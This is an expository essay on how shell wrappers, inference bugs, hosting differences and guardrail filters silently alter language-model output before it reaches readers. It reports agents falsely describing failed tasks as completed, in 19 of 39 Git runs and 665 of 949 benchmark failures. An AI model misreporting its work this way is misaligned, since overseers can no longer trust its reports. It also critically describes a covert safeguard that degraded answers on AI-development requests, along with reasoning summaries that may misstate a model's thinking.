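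The clearest measurement of harm comes from Dip and colleagues, who tested automatic repair of the tool results that go into a model, not of the model's output. In their main test, an agent queried a catalogue for how many of its 400 records met several conditions, and the catalogue sometimes ignored one of the conditions. The harness could detect this with extra queries, because the number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't must add up to the total, provided no record is missing the relevant value. If the numbers didn't add up, the harness could either withhold the count or attempt an automatic repair by trying to work out the count another way.

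Repair gave the correct count 57.3% of the time on the kinds of fault Dip and colleagues designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 36 tasks on each, using the harness without a model.

| Response to a failed check | Correct count | Wrong count | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

All 53 wrong counts in the first row come from faults that the check couldn't detect, and they also occur in the second row. The other 49 wrong counts in the second row were repairs that the harness had labelled as verified. Repair added 38 correct counts, so more than half of the new answers were wrong.

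The error rate depended on the fault. All 36 repairs were correct when the catalogue skipped some records between pages, but 34 of 36 were wrong when part of the data was missing. A developer who had tested only the first fault would have had good reason to trust the repair. The same could happen with rules for model output, since a rule that handles missing brackets perfectly in testing may later receive a truncated path. Both the "verified" label and a successful schema check give right and wrong repairs the same approval.

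## Correct output changed by accident on its way

Unlike repair software, which edits output because something is wrong with it, some software damages correct output even though nobody wrote a rule to change it. The best evidence is about shell commands, because the shell's own parser can show whether two versions of a command do the same thing. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published the first measurements of this damage in real use. As before, a badly chosen command that arrives intact doesn't count as changed.

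### Five hops and four kinds of damage

On Windows, Claude Code sends many of its commands to Git Bash, a Windows version of the Bash shell. Two of the five hops described earlier matter most here. The host wrapper adds text around the command before it starts the shell, and the process interface is where the operating system passes the arguments to the program.

When one program starts another, Linux passes the arguments as a list, but Windows passes them as a single line of text that the new program has to split. On Windows, a value with spaces or quotation marks therefore arrives intact only if both programs follow the same rules. Yang and colleagues found four ways a command can change as it passes from one program to the next. The examples here are partly constructed.

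| Kind of change | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Quote consumption: a second parse uses up the quotation marks | `print("hi")` | `print(hi)` |
| Re-expansion: a hop treats literal text as an instruction | A message containing `%PATH%` | The message with the computer's list of program folders in that place |
| Truncation: a hop cuts the text off | A command of three lines | The first line |
| Arity change: a hop drops or splits an argument | `4471 "" 0` | `4471 0` |

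The last row could be a call to the insurer's claims program with a claim number, a decision the model left empty, and an amount. Windows PowerShell 5.1, a Microsoft shell, can drop the empty argument. The program then receives two values instead of three and may read the amount as the decision.

Git Bash can cut a quoted argument after 8,186 characters. It also merges pairs of backslashes into single ones, which undoes correct escaping. Suppose a model uses a shell command to write a Python file containing the line `path = "D:\\test\\foo.py"`. The line on disk becomes `path = "D:\test\foo.py"`, and Python misreads the path just as the JSON parser did in the earlier example. The file is written successfully, so the agent gets no error until something tries to use the path, if it gets one at all.

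### Recording what arrived

An agent's log doesn't show what the shell received, and rerunning an old command to find out would be unsafe because it might delete files or resend a message. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the program that would execute the command with a "witness", which reports the text it receives without running it.

For Bash, the witness is a start-up file named in the BASH_ENV environment variable. Bash reads this file after the command has passed through the harness's real wrapper but before executing the command. For PowerShell, the witness parses the script without executing it and replaces each program with a harmless probe that records the arguments. The receiver's own parser then compares the two versions, and the change is attributed to the first hop at which they differ.

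To test the method, the researchers planted known faults in a path that otherwise delivered everything correctly. Of the 168 injections, 30 changed what the target received. The method identified the faulty hop in all 30 cases and raised no false alarms in the other 138.

### How often commands change

The main data are 47,828 shell commands that two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran on Windows over 11 weeks, in 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. Most commands are too simple to go wrong, so Yang and colleagues first selected the "exposed" ones, whose text a hop may mishandle. A Bash command counts as exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes or a heredoc (a block of text embedded in the command), or if it is at least 1,000 characters long. A PowerShell command counts if it passes a program an argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash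 or a space.

Of 11,982 exposed commands, 1,199 (10.0%) changed. Among exposed Bash commands from Claude Code, 902 of 7,491 (12.0%) changed. The share rose to 67.0% for commands with a pair of backslashes and to 100% for commands at least 8,000 characters long.

These rates describe commands chosen for their risky text. The 1,199 changed commands are 2.5% of all 47,828. That figure is somewhat too low, because the replay used the shortest wrapper that the harness generates. At least 231 more commands changed only under the longer wrapper of their own session, which brings the total to about 3%. But the six developers may not be typical. In sessions from two outside developers on Windows, only 7 of 657 exposed commands changed. A developer can still run into the problem fairly often at these rates, since a quarter of the company's sessions contained at least one changed command.

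Most of the changed Bash commands had lost backslashes. Yang and colleagues found that 663 of these ran, and 535 of those (80.7%) returned no error to the agent. In the replay, 11 commands that had lost their ending ran, and all of them produced an error. The smaller edit was therefore more dangerous, much as a single added brace was in the repair of truncated output.

On Linux, every command that a harness passed to Bash as an argument arrived as written. This held for 1,779 commands from four harnesses, 4,012 from nine developers using Claude Code and Codex, and 161,214 from outside Codex sessions. Commands changed only where a harness handled the text itself before Bash parsed it. Terminus-2, a harness that many entries on a public leaderboard use, types its commands into an interactive terminal, where a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can call up an earlier command.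 The researchers retyped 245 batches of keystrokes containing one of these risks, and 186 changed. Developers can therefore avoid much of the damage by changing how the harness starts the shell.

Tools that don't involve a shell can also change correct output. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In tests with deliberately awkward values, 10 of 22 MCP servers changed at least one value. A server for fetching web pages reported success after turning a backslash in an address into a forward slash, as did a file server on Windows that wrote the contents meant for a file named `a:b` into a hidden part of a file named `a`.

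### What the agent does next

In the company's sessions, 426 commands failed with a Bash or Python parse error. Yang and colleagues attribute 306 of these failures to the path, 84 to the model, and 36 to another interpreter that the command had started. The agent recovered from 162 of the 306 by retrying, which took two to eight steps. It gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried the other 114. Each command that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean request.

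In one experiment, 13 models were given the trivial task of recording a change in Git, the version-control program, with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command. The test harness appended it to a PowerShell command line, as Aider does on Windows, and the intended message was saved in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although it had failed.

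False reports were also common on a larger benchmark, which includes tasks built around changes seen in real use. Agents described 665 of 949 failed runs on the risky tasks as completed. The figure includes failures from any cause, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a changed command, but it shows that an agent's own report is a poor way to discover one.

The path can also change which model scores higher. On 135 tasks that each need a chain of dependent tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 29 more than Hermes-3, a model based on Llama, when both sent their calls directly as JSON. When the calls went through PowerShell, Hermes-3 was ahead by two or three tasks, depending on how the harness started the shell. Repairing the damaged hops put Qwen2.5-72B ahead again, but only by five tasks with one way of starting the shell and four with the other.

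Most of the original lead had therefore disappeared for another reason. The three Qwen models in the test answered 6 to 26 fewer tasks when they had to write Bash commands instead of JSON, even though every command arrived as written, while Hermes-3 lost none. A reversal by two or three tasks out of 135, with one attempt each, is also quite small. The drop in absolute scores is a clearer result, with one combination of model and PowerShell launch producing only two correct answers.

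### Why the model gets the blame

The automated judge described earlier, which read whole logs, attributed 97 of 102 failures to the model, although the path had caused 56 of them. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, using the published instructions of Who&When, a method for finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Yang and colleagues chose the 102 failures to include examples of each kind of cause, so 56 out of 102 isn't an estimate of how often the path is at fault.

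The other ways of using the same judge did little better. When it went through the log step by step, it correctly attributed 29 of the 56 failures to the path but also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to it. When it searched the log by repeated halving, it made 25 correct attributions and 20 wrong ones. Neither result is much better than guessing. The witness method, which uses no language model, identified 54 of the 56 and made one wrong attribution.

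Qwen2.5-72B is an old model, and a current one might recognise some symptoms of PowerShell. A newer model, qwen3-coder-plus, made no false accusations but found only 8 of the 56. The log would have the same gap for a better judge, which would still have to work out from the shell's rules what had arrived. A company that uses such judges to decide which model to buy, or what to correct in training, could fix the wrong component. The same uncertainty makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a bad result.

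### Delivering a command intact or refusing it

Adding more quotation marks or backslashes to protect a command often moves the damage to the next parser, so INTACT, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. For Claude Code on Windows, it saves the command in a file and gives the wrapper a short instruction to run that file. For PowerShell, it can encode the whole script in letters and digits that need no quoting. Where no such channel exists, it refuses the command and reports which hop would have changed it.

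INTACT may alter the text to preserve the action. For one kind of PowerShell launch, INTACT changes `print("hi")` to `print(\"hi\")`, because the receiving program will turn that back into the original. This is a faithful delivery by the standard of contract meaning. But altering the text creates a risk, since many harnesses ask the user to approve commands or check them against a list of permitted ones. A user who sees only an instruction to run some file can't judge what that file does. Yang and colleagues say such a tool must let the harness apply its permission rules to the original command, and their version for Claude Code does so.

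To measure the effect of the repair alone, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions from 173 benchmark failures that involved a changed command, with the damaged hops repaired. The task succeeded in 137 cases (79.2%). None of 187 failures without a changed command succeeded when replayed the same way, which is good evidence that INTACT corrects the path rather than simply giving the agent a second chance. Most of the unrecovered cases failed at an action that no hop had altered, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

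A fault at one hop can hide a fault at another. On the PowerShell launch that damages commands twice, repairing the process interface alone recovered none of the 69 recoverable failures, repairing the wrapper alone recovered 31, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who fixes one fault and still sees some tests fail could therefore be wrong to blame the model.

The two Qwen2.5 models did not do significantly better on the chained tasks when the result of a call included both the command as sent and the command as received. Describing the path in the prompt made one model do worse, because it began joining commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 rejects. Announcing a change therefore has limited value, at least when the agent being told can't alter the path.

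In the company's real sessions, INTACT rerouted 227 commands that would otherwise have changed, typically adding four milliseconds per command. Its developers ran these tests, so an independent trial on other people's machines would be useful. The refusals are probably the part most worth copying, because they replace a silent change with an error that identifies the real cause, and they don't require guessing the intended command.

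### Faults while the text is being produced

All of this damage happens after the model has produced its text. Other accidents happen while the inference engine is still generating it, so there is no undamaged original to compare with.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering with strings of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an attempt to improve the service had introduced a fault in the step that chooses the numbers that represent tokens. On certain configurations of graphics processors, this step produced slightly wrong numbers, and therefore the wrong words. ChatGPT was operating normally again within eight hours of the first notice, no doubt partly because the errors were easy to notice.

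Subtler faults take longer to find. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of a September incident, describes how an investigation into degraded answers continued into the following week. Anthropic found more than one root cause, added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models, and then published a technical postmortem.

A bug in Codex's constrained decoding made some answers change language partway through. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the bug, which OpenAI found while investigating weeks of complaints that the agent had got worse. The bug pushed the text into token sequences unlike anything the model normally handles. In the example, an English explanation of where a program calls a certain function ends with a coherent Korean sentence about what to change if the function is removed, so a user who can't read Korean misses that instruction.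 OpenAI put the share of affected sessions at under 0.25% and found no single large cause for the complaints as a whole.

The worst faults for a user are those that leave the answer fluent. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 reports of silent errors in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running open models. Among the 70 resolved reports, the most common symptom was a loss of accuracy in text that looked normal. In one report, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to work out the price of a food order. With the reference software, it correctly added $15, $3 and $2, then a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip, to get $29. With vLLM, it listed the same three prices but added them as "15 + 15 + 15 = 45" and gave a total of $100, which doesn't follow from its own figures. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, an error in how vLLM gave the model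 access to earlier text.

An error of that kind isn't strictly a change by middleware, because it alters the probabilities before any sampler uses them. But the customer can't tell the difference, and reads $100 under the name of a model whose published weights would have given $29.

Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built to diagnose such errors, works similarly to the witness. It runs the model in a trusted implementation and in the suspect one, then compares the intermediate results component by component to find where they begin to diverge. On its first attempt it found the cause in 80% of known cases, at an average cost of about $30 each. It also found four new errors, which the developers of vLLM and SGLang confirmed. Ordinary testing seems to miss many of these faults. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and a popular model library, which found that existing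 tests had missed most of the bugs.

### The same open model from different hosts

Differences between companies that host the same open model also affect tool calls. After users complained, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to measure these differences. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It scores whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls fit the tool's schema. The table shows some results for one version of the model on 15 November 2025.

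| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Some disagreement is normal because the model draws its tokens at random. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agreed with the reference about 84% of the time. Nebius fell far below that, and the model called a tool only half as often there as on the official service. An agent using Nebius would often have answered in prose when the same model elsewhere would have looked something up.

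vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's official results, which at first produced 218 successful tool calls compared with Moonshot's 1,286. Most of the missing calls were never emitted, because of two faults in the way the software built the prompt. A third fault destroyed calls that the model did emit. The parser required each call to carry a label such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, which broke its official format but still named the tool, the parser crashed on the missing prefix and discarded the whole call.

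With the prompts corrected, the count rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which masks every tool that isn't on offer. The perfect reference score is therefore partly a product of middleware. The lack of such a mask probably explains much of the gap for other hosts with scores in the seventies, though the table doesn't list causes. A host without the mask returns the model's mistake, while the official service returns a valid call to which the model may have assigned a lower probability. The valid call is more useful to most customers, but it isn't closer to what the model would have produced without the mask.

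Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later model Kimi K2.6, reports that a significant share of odd benchmark results came from wrong sampler settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed nucleus setting when the model is reasoning. Moonshot also tested various hosts and found widespread differences from its own service. Its findings call for some caution because it competes with these hosts. However, it has published the tools and half of the original test requests, so a host can check the result.

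The differences appear with DeepSeek's models as well as Kimi. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, sent six outside hosts of DeepSeek's models 600 requests each, repeating 12 fixed prompts, and counted the one-token replies. They compared the frequencies with the probabilities from DeepSeek's official service. The KL divergence was practically zero when they tested the official service against itself. For the six outside hosts it was between 0.12 and 0.57, and all six differed by more than chance would explain.

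It's impossible to tell from the text alone whether the cause is an older version of the model, lower numerical precision or different sampling software. Wu and colleagues also found little connection between the size of the difference and accuracy on graduate-level science questions, so a host can shift the probabilities without making the model noticeably worse on average. A small shift could still matter to a single customer. If the insurer's model is nearly undecided between two answers, the shift could change which one it gives, so moving to a cheaper host might alter decisions even if the model's name and the insurer's own software stay the same.

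Hosts also differ in how they report failure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* lists cases in which a failed request returned a success status code with either an empty body or an error message inside the response. The study gives no rates for these cases. A program that checks only the status code would treat the empty body as the model's answer, and if the insurer's software fills an empty decision with "deny", the claim would be rejected because of a fault at the host.

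## Filters that redact, replace or rewrite the model's answer

Unlike shell faults and engine bugs, guardrails change answers on purpose. A provider or deployer uses them to keep some content from reaching the reader. Guardrails act in four ways, which differ in what the reader can notice.

| Action | What arrives | What the reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Nothing, or an error | An answer is missing |
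| Redaction | The answer with pieces cut out or masked | A gap or a tag, if the software leaves one |
| Replacement | A stock refusal or another model's answer | A refusal is obvious, but another model's answer needs a label |
| Rewriting | An edited version of the answer | Usually nothing |

Vendors use these words differently. Amazon's Bedrock service "blocks" an answer by replacing it with a preset message, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. That would count as replacement in the table. Guardrails AI, an open-source package, has an action called "fix" that may redact or rewrite, depending on which check triggers it.

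### From a score to an edit

Most guardrails start with a classifier, a program that scores a text for one kind of content, and act if the score passes a threshold. The threshold affects how much harmless text the filter catches, and deployers can't always change it. IBM fixes the threshold for its personal-data filter at 0.8, according to its *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*.

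The classifier may itself be a language model. Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, trained a small one to judge whether an answer contains a hallucination, meaning something false, invented or irrelevant. Their software takes the ten likeliest first tokens of the judge's reply, adds up the probabilities of those that belong to "Yes" and to "No", and computes

P(hallucinated) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

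It flags the answer if the chance of hallucination is 0.5 or above. Like the insurer's two-value schema, the calculation ignores every reply except "Yes" and "No". If the judge gave "Yes" a probability of 3%, "No" 2% and "I can't tell" most of the rest, the reported chance of hallucination would be 60%. Training the judge to begin with "Yes" or "No" should make such cases rare.

Software needs only the score to block an answer. To redact one, it must also locate the offending words, and to rewrite one, it needs replacements for them. In Han and colleagues' system, the judge explains the error and another model uses the explanation to revise the answer.

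Developers who use Guardrails AI choose what happens when a check fails. The documentation page *Validator OnFail Actions* lists options that include asking the model again, dropping the faulty field, returning nothing, raising an error, and "fix", which edits the output. In the page's example, the model writes "damn you!" and "fix" changes it to "you!". The sample code deletes "damn" wherever it occurs, so it would also turn "damning evidence" into "ing evidence".

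That fix is a toy, but another in the same package deletes every sentence the software estimates to be hallucinated. Suppose the insurer's model writes, "We will pay $1,200. This depends on Dr Adler's report." If the filter can't find the report among its sources and deletes the second sentence, the customer receives an unconditional promise, even though the filter hasn't changed any of the remaining words.

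Developers can find out about a fix from the package's history, which records each failed check. But in an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on fail actions*, a filter replaces a name and an email address with tags, and the field that reports whether validation passed is still "True". The value means that the delivered text is acceptable, so a program that reads only this field can't detect the edit. As applications grow more complex, the company recommends raising errors instead of fixing the output or asking the model again, because errors give developers more control over what happens next (Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*).

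### Masked names, ages and links

Bedrock's mask replaces personal data with its type. It leaves titles alone, so the insurer's sentence "cannot be paid until Dr Adler's report arrives" would become "cannot be paid until Dr {NAME}'s report arrives". This is much better than deleting the rest of the sentence, because the customer can see that a report is missing and that a filter has removed a name. However, a customer with two doctors won't know which one to call.

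Redacting other categories can remove the information a reader needs from an answer. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types, including ages and web addresses. A redacted letter might tell a customer to upload the report at "{URL}", or explain that someone doesn't qualify because they are "{AGE}".

Disease names are a likely source of mistakes because many include a person's name. AWS makes an exception for names that are part of an organisation or address, but lists none for diseases. If the filter mistook "Parkinson" for a patient's name, "the policy excludes Parkinson's disease" would become "the policy excludes {NAME}'s disease". AWS describes its detector as probabilistic and warns that it works less well on single words and short phrases. The documentation gives no error rates, so a hospital or insurer has to measure them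 on its own texts, and should count both the needed facts the filter removes and the private ones it misses.

The mask also doesn't cover the arguments of tool calls, so an agent could write a customer's email address into a file while its chat reply shows "{EMAIL}". Someone who reads only the chat would be misled about what the file contains. The deployer is better informed than the customer, because Bedrock's trace output keeps each value the filter matched.

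### Editors that correct the facts

Microsoft's Azure service goes further and rewrites. Its correction feature, which katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, announced as a preview, compares an answer with documents that the deployer supplies. Where the two conflict, the service returns a corrected text that follows the documents. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives several examples, including these:

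| Model's answer | Source document | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|
| The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1065. | The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1066. | The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1066. |
| The interest rate is 5%. | As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%. | The interest rate is 4.5%. |
| The patient name is Kevin. | The patient name is Jane. | The patient name is Jane. |

The first correction is plainly an improvement. The second answers the question "What is the current interest rate?" but drops the date that would have warned the reader how old the figure is. The 5% might be right by now. The tool improves the answer's agreement with the documents, and Microsoft advises deployers to use recent sources. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as "fixing factual errors", but The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that the company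 has also stressed that the tool doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy.

The third example should worry a hospital most, although it looks as harmless as the first. A mismatch of names may mean that the software fetched the wrong patient's record. If so, the correction puts Jane's name on a text about Kevin and removes the only sign of the error.

Researchers recognised early that an editor can fix a fact and spoil the rest. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an editor that writes questions about a text, searches for evidence, and changes the parts that the evidence contradicts. They scored it on preservation as well as on support from the evidence. Part of the preservation score came from people who judged whether the edited text kept the original's intent. The rest came from counting the characters that changed:

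preservation = 1 − (characters inserted, deleted or substituted) / (length of the original)

with a minimum of zero. The count alone would mislead. Turning "The claim is covered." into "The claim is not covered." inserts four characters, including a space, into a text of 21, so the reversed sentence scores 81%. That is why the human judgement matters, and why later work turned to entailment tests, which check whether one text follows from another.

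Other correction models are trained for safety. In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of original and corrected answers, then attached it to many larger models without changing them. By their measures, the corrected answers were on average more helpful and less harmful. Neither measure covers whether the correction preserves the original answer's meaning, so a correction model could score well on both by writing a better answer of its own.

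The repair model from Han and colleagues has the same gap. They report that it reduces hallucinations with 80.7% accuracy, which leaves roughly one flagged answer in five uncorrected. That figure doesn't measure what happened to the true statements around the error. Their simpler rules handled malicious web links, an easier task, with 100% accuracy in about a second per query.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines loss as the average of U(y) − U(y′), where U scores how useful an answer is, y is the model's output and y′ is the answer delivered. The authors argue that reducing the harm that gets through always makes answers less useful, blocks more harmless text or takes longer. They work for a company that sells guardrails, and they included its product in the comparison. The guardrails they model either pass an answer or suppress it, so the results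 don't cover rewriting. The measure would also miss a change between two answers with the same usefulness score, such as a confident approval and an equally confident denial.

### Answers that stop or vanish

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the service couldn't write the name "David Mayer". The reply broke off with an error message saying that ChatGPT was unable to produce a response. Users could see that the answer had stopped but not why, and people came up with theories. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Users found several other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false statements about him.

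In January 2025, users who asked DeepSeek's app about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings sometimes saw an answer appear, then saw the app replace it with a line saying that the question was beyond its scope. Anyone who looked at the screen only after the replacement would see what looked like an ordinary refusal by the model, even though the model had answered and the app had removed the answer.

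Chat products can end up deleting text that readers have already seen, because they show an answer while the model is still producing it, and a filter that needs the whole answer can only act at the end. Guardrails AI's fix, filter and "return nothing" actions don't support this kind of streaming, so developers have to make readers wait or give up those actions. In a software package from January Labs, the guardrails run only if the developer's program reads the stream through one particular function, and another function delivers the same answer unfiltered.

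### When a different model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that redirect some requests to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). It promised to tell users about every switch and expected switches in under 5% of sessions.

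Replacements are far more common in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same, at 80% and 80.3%. So how much replacement lowers a score depends heavily on the task, and a score published for one model can partly reflect another model's work.

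The original system card also described a fourth safeguard, which the launch announcement left out. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Willison (2026) quoted the passage, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and listed three methods: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal state in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small set of parameters.

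None of these methods edits finished text. Prompt changes come before the model computes anything, and the other two methods alter the probabilities, as the vLLM bug did with the food order. A log therefore contains no better answer to compare with the weak one. The change is still silent, because the user gets no notice. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document, but did not disclose the individual occasions when it applied.

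Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Ready (2026), who trains small models for a travel app, considered this small number irrelevant. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready argued that a developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was insoluble or a hidden rule had taken effect. Ready is right, and the harm extends well beyond the affected requests, since every poor answer on a nearby subject becomes suspect.

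The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". The revised system card of 11 June describes an announced switch instead, and records that early prototypes of the hidden version had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

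The Claude apps now show a notice after each switch and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how to turn switching off, in which case the conversation pauses instead. The newer Opus models have similar notices, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

When a developer uses Fable through its programming interface, by contrast, a flagged request stops by default, and the response carries a success code and a reason for stopping. The developer can opt in to a fallback to another model, which the response then records. Either way, the notice goes to the developer's program. The classifiers screen attached files as well as the user's message, and toxicology is among the subjects they screen for, so an insurance claim with a toxicology report might go to a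 different model from the claim before it. The insurer could learn this from the response, but its customer would know only if the insurer passed the notice on.

### Summaries of the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI (2024) reports that it trained its o1 models to do this, but that ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a separate model instead of the reasoning itself. This case is hard to classify because the answer is unedited and a summary is expected to leave things out, yet readers who consult the summary to learn what the first model was thinking get a second model's account.

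In the example of the insurer's claim, the grammar doesn't cover Claude's thinking, which may be the only place where "the evidence is insufficient" appears. If the model then answers "deny", a summarizer might condense the thinking to "Weighed the evidence and decided against the claim". Each part of that summary is defensible, but it omits the model's judgment that the evidence was insufficient.

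OpenAI reused the summarizer from its earlier o1-preview model and relied on the tests from that launch, which mainly checked whether summaries contained forbidden content. A summary can pass those tests and still misreport the reasoning. A test of accuracy would show people the full reasoning next to the summary and ask what had changed, but outsiders can't easily run one because they don't have the original. OpenAI also cautioned that the full reasoning might not be faithful, "in the future or even now", so even a perfect summary could mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

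Readers may not know whether the reasoning they see is raw or summarised. In a forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a commenter tried to tell from the style of Claude's displayed reasoning and guessed that it was usually raw. Asking the model for the original doesn't solve this. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning of its Fable models. Users of Opus 5 can still ask why Claude did something, but the reply is new output, not a record of the earlier reasoning.

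### The deployer's right to edit

The usual defence of guardrails is that the deployer, not the model, is entitled to decide what to publish. The insurer is responsible for its letters whichever program drafted them. A manager who cuts a colleague's draft wrongs nobody, and a model has a weaker claim to its words than a colleague does. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the model's output has no meaning of its own, editing it doesn't distort any message.

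This is convincing for blocking and masking, and also for rewriting, as long as the deployer publishes the result as its own. It is harder to apply when the deployer presents the rewrite as the model's words. Suppose the insurer's website has a page headed "What our AI assessor found". The model writes, "The policy probably covers this, but I can't be sure without Dr Adler's report." A rewriting filter, meant to prevent rash promises, changes this to "The policy does not cover this."

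If that sentence appeared in a letter from the insurer, the customer could dispute it as the insurer's decision. On the assessor's page, it is a false report of what the model found. The customer may well give up, thinking that a system with no stake in the money has read the papers and found against the claim. Similarly, a newspaper may cut an interview or choose not to print it, but it may not change the words and still present them as a quotation.

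If people think of an assistant as a whole product, filters included, then whatever it delivers is its own words. This argument has some force for a chatbot with a brand name and light editing, but much less where the name identifies a particular model that the customer chose and paid for. Software can also write in the first person on the model's behalf. The sample filter from January Labs includes the sentence "Let me rephrase without restricted terms", which a programmer wrote before the model had produced anything. That sentence is harmless, but the same few lines of code could just as easily insert "I found no cover for this claim".

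The defence also assumes that the deployer decides. With Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the provider decided, and companies building on the model were among those who weren't told. They couldn't judge whether to publish a weakened answer because they didn't know which answers were weak. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse this kind of work but still calls the concealment a serious mistake.

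Security is a better argument for silence than ownership, since each visible block helps an attacker work out what a filter catches. But Anthropic announced its switches for biology and cybersecurity from the start, even though it feared the gravest misuse in those areas. Visibility did have a drawback, because the company warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers. Whatever disclosure the law requires, a deployer can easily avoid the worst of the problem by putting its own name on the text it has rewritten.

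## Guarantees that meaning is preserved

A deployer that presents edited text as the model's own answer needs some assurance that the editing preserved the meaning. A useful guarantee specifies a relation between the emitted and the delivered output and includes evidence that the relation always holds, but the label "meaning-preserving" provides neither. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) applies a similar label to changes designed to preserve the meaning that matters for a task, and describes this as a working definition rather than a formal one. The paper also requires that software can undo the change, but notes that reversibility isn't enough. A program that swapped "approve" and "deny" throughout the insurer's letters would change every decision to its opposite, even though software could undo the swap.

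### From valid syntax to proof

The guarantees range from valid syntax to mathematical proof. Most come from software described earlier, but this section adds two. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test to reject rewrites that change an answer's meaning. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the programs it produces behave as specified in their source code.

| Guarantee | Offered by | Output that meets it but misstates the model |
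|---|---|---|
| The output parses | OpenRouter's repair service | A deletion command that broke off at a parent folder, with a quotation mark and a brace added |
| It fits the schema | OpenAI, Anthropic | "deny" for the claim with missing papers |
| Answers appear in the model's own proportions | CARS and other corrected samplers | "deny" in 62.5% of runs on that claim, though the model's likeliest answer was neither decision |
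| The receiver's parser finds the same action | INTACT | The file path with a tab in it, delivered exactly as the model wrote it |
| A statistical test finds the same meaning | Gong and colleagues | "always" in place of "often" |
| A proof shows the same behaviour | CompCert | Machine code that runs the wrong function because a mask had already changed the source code |

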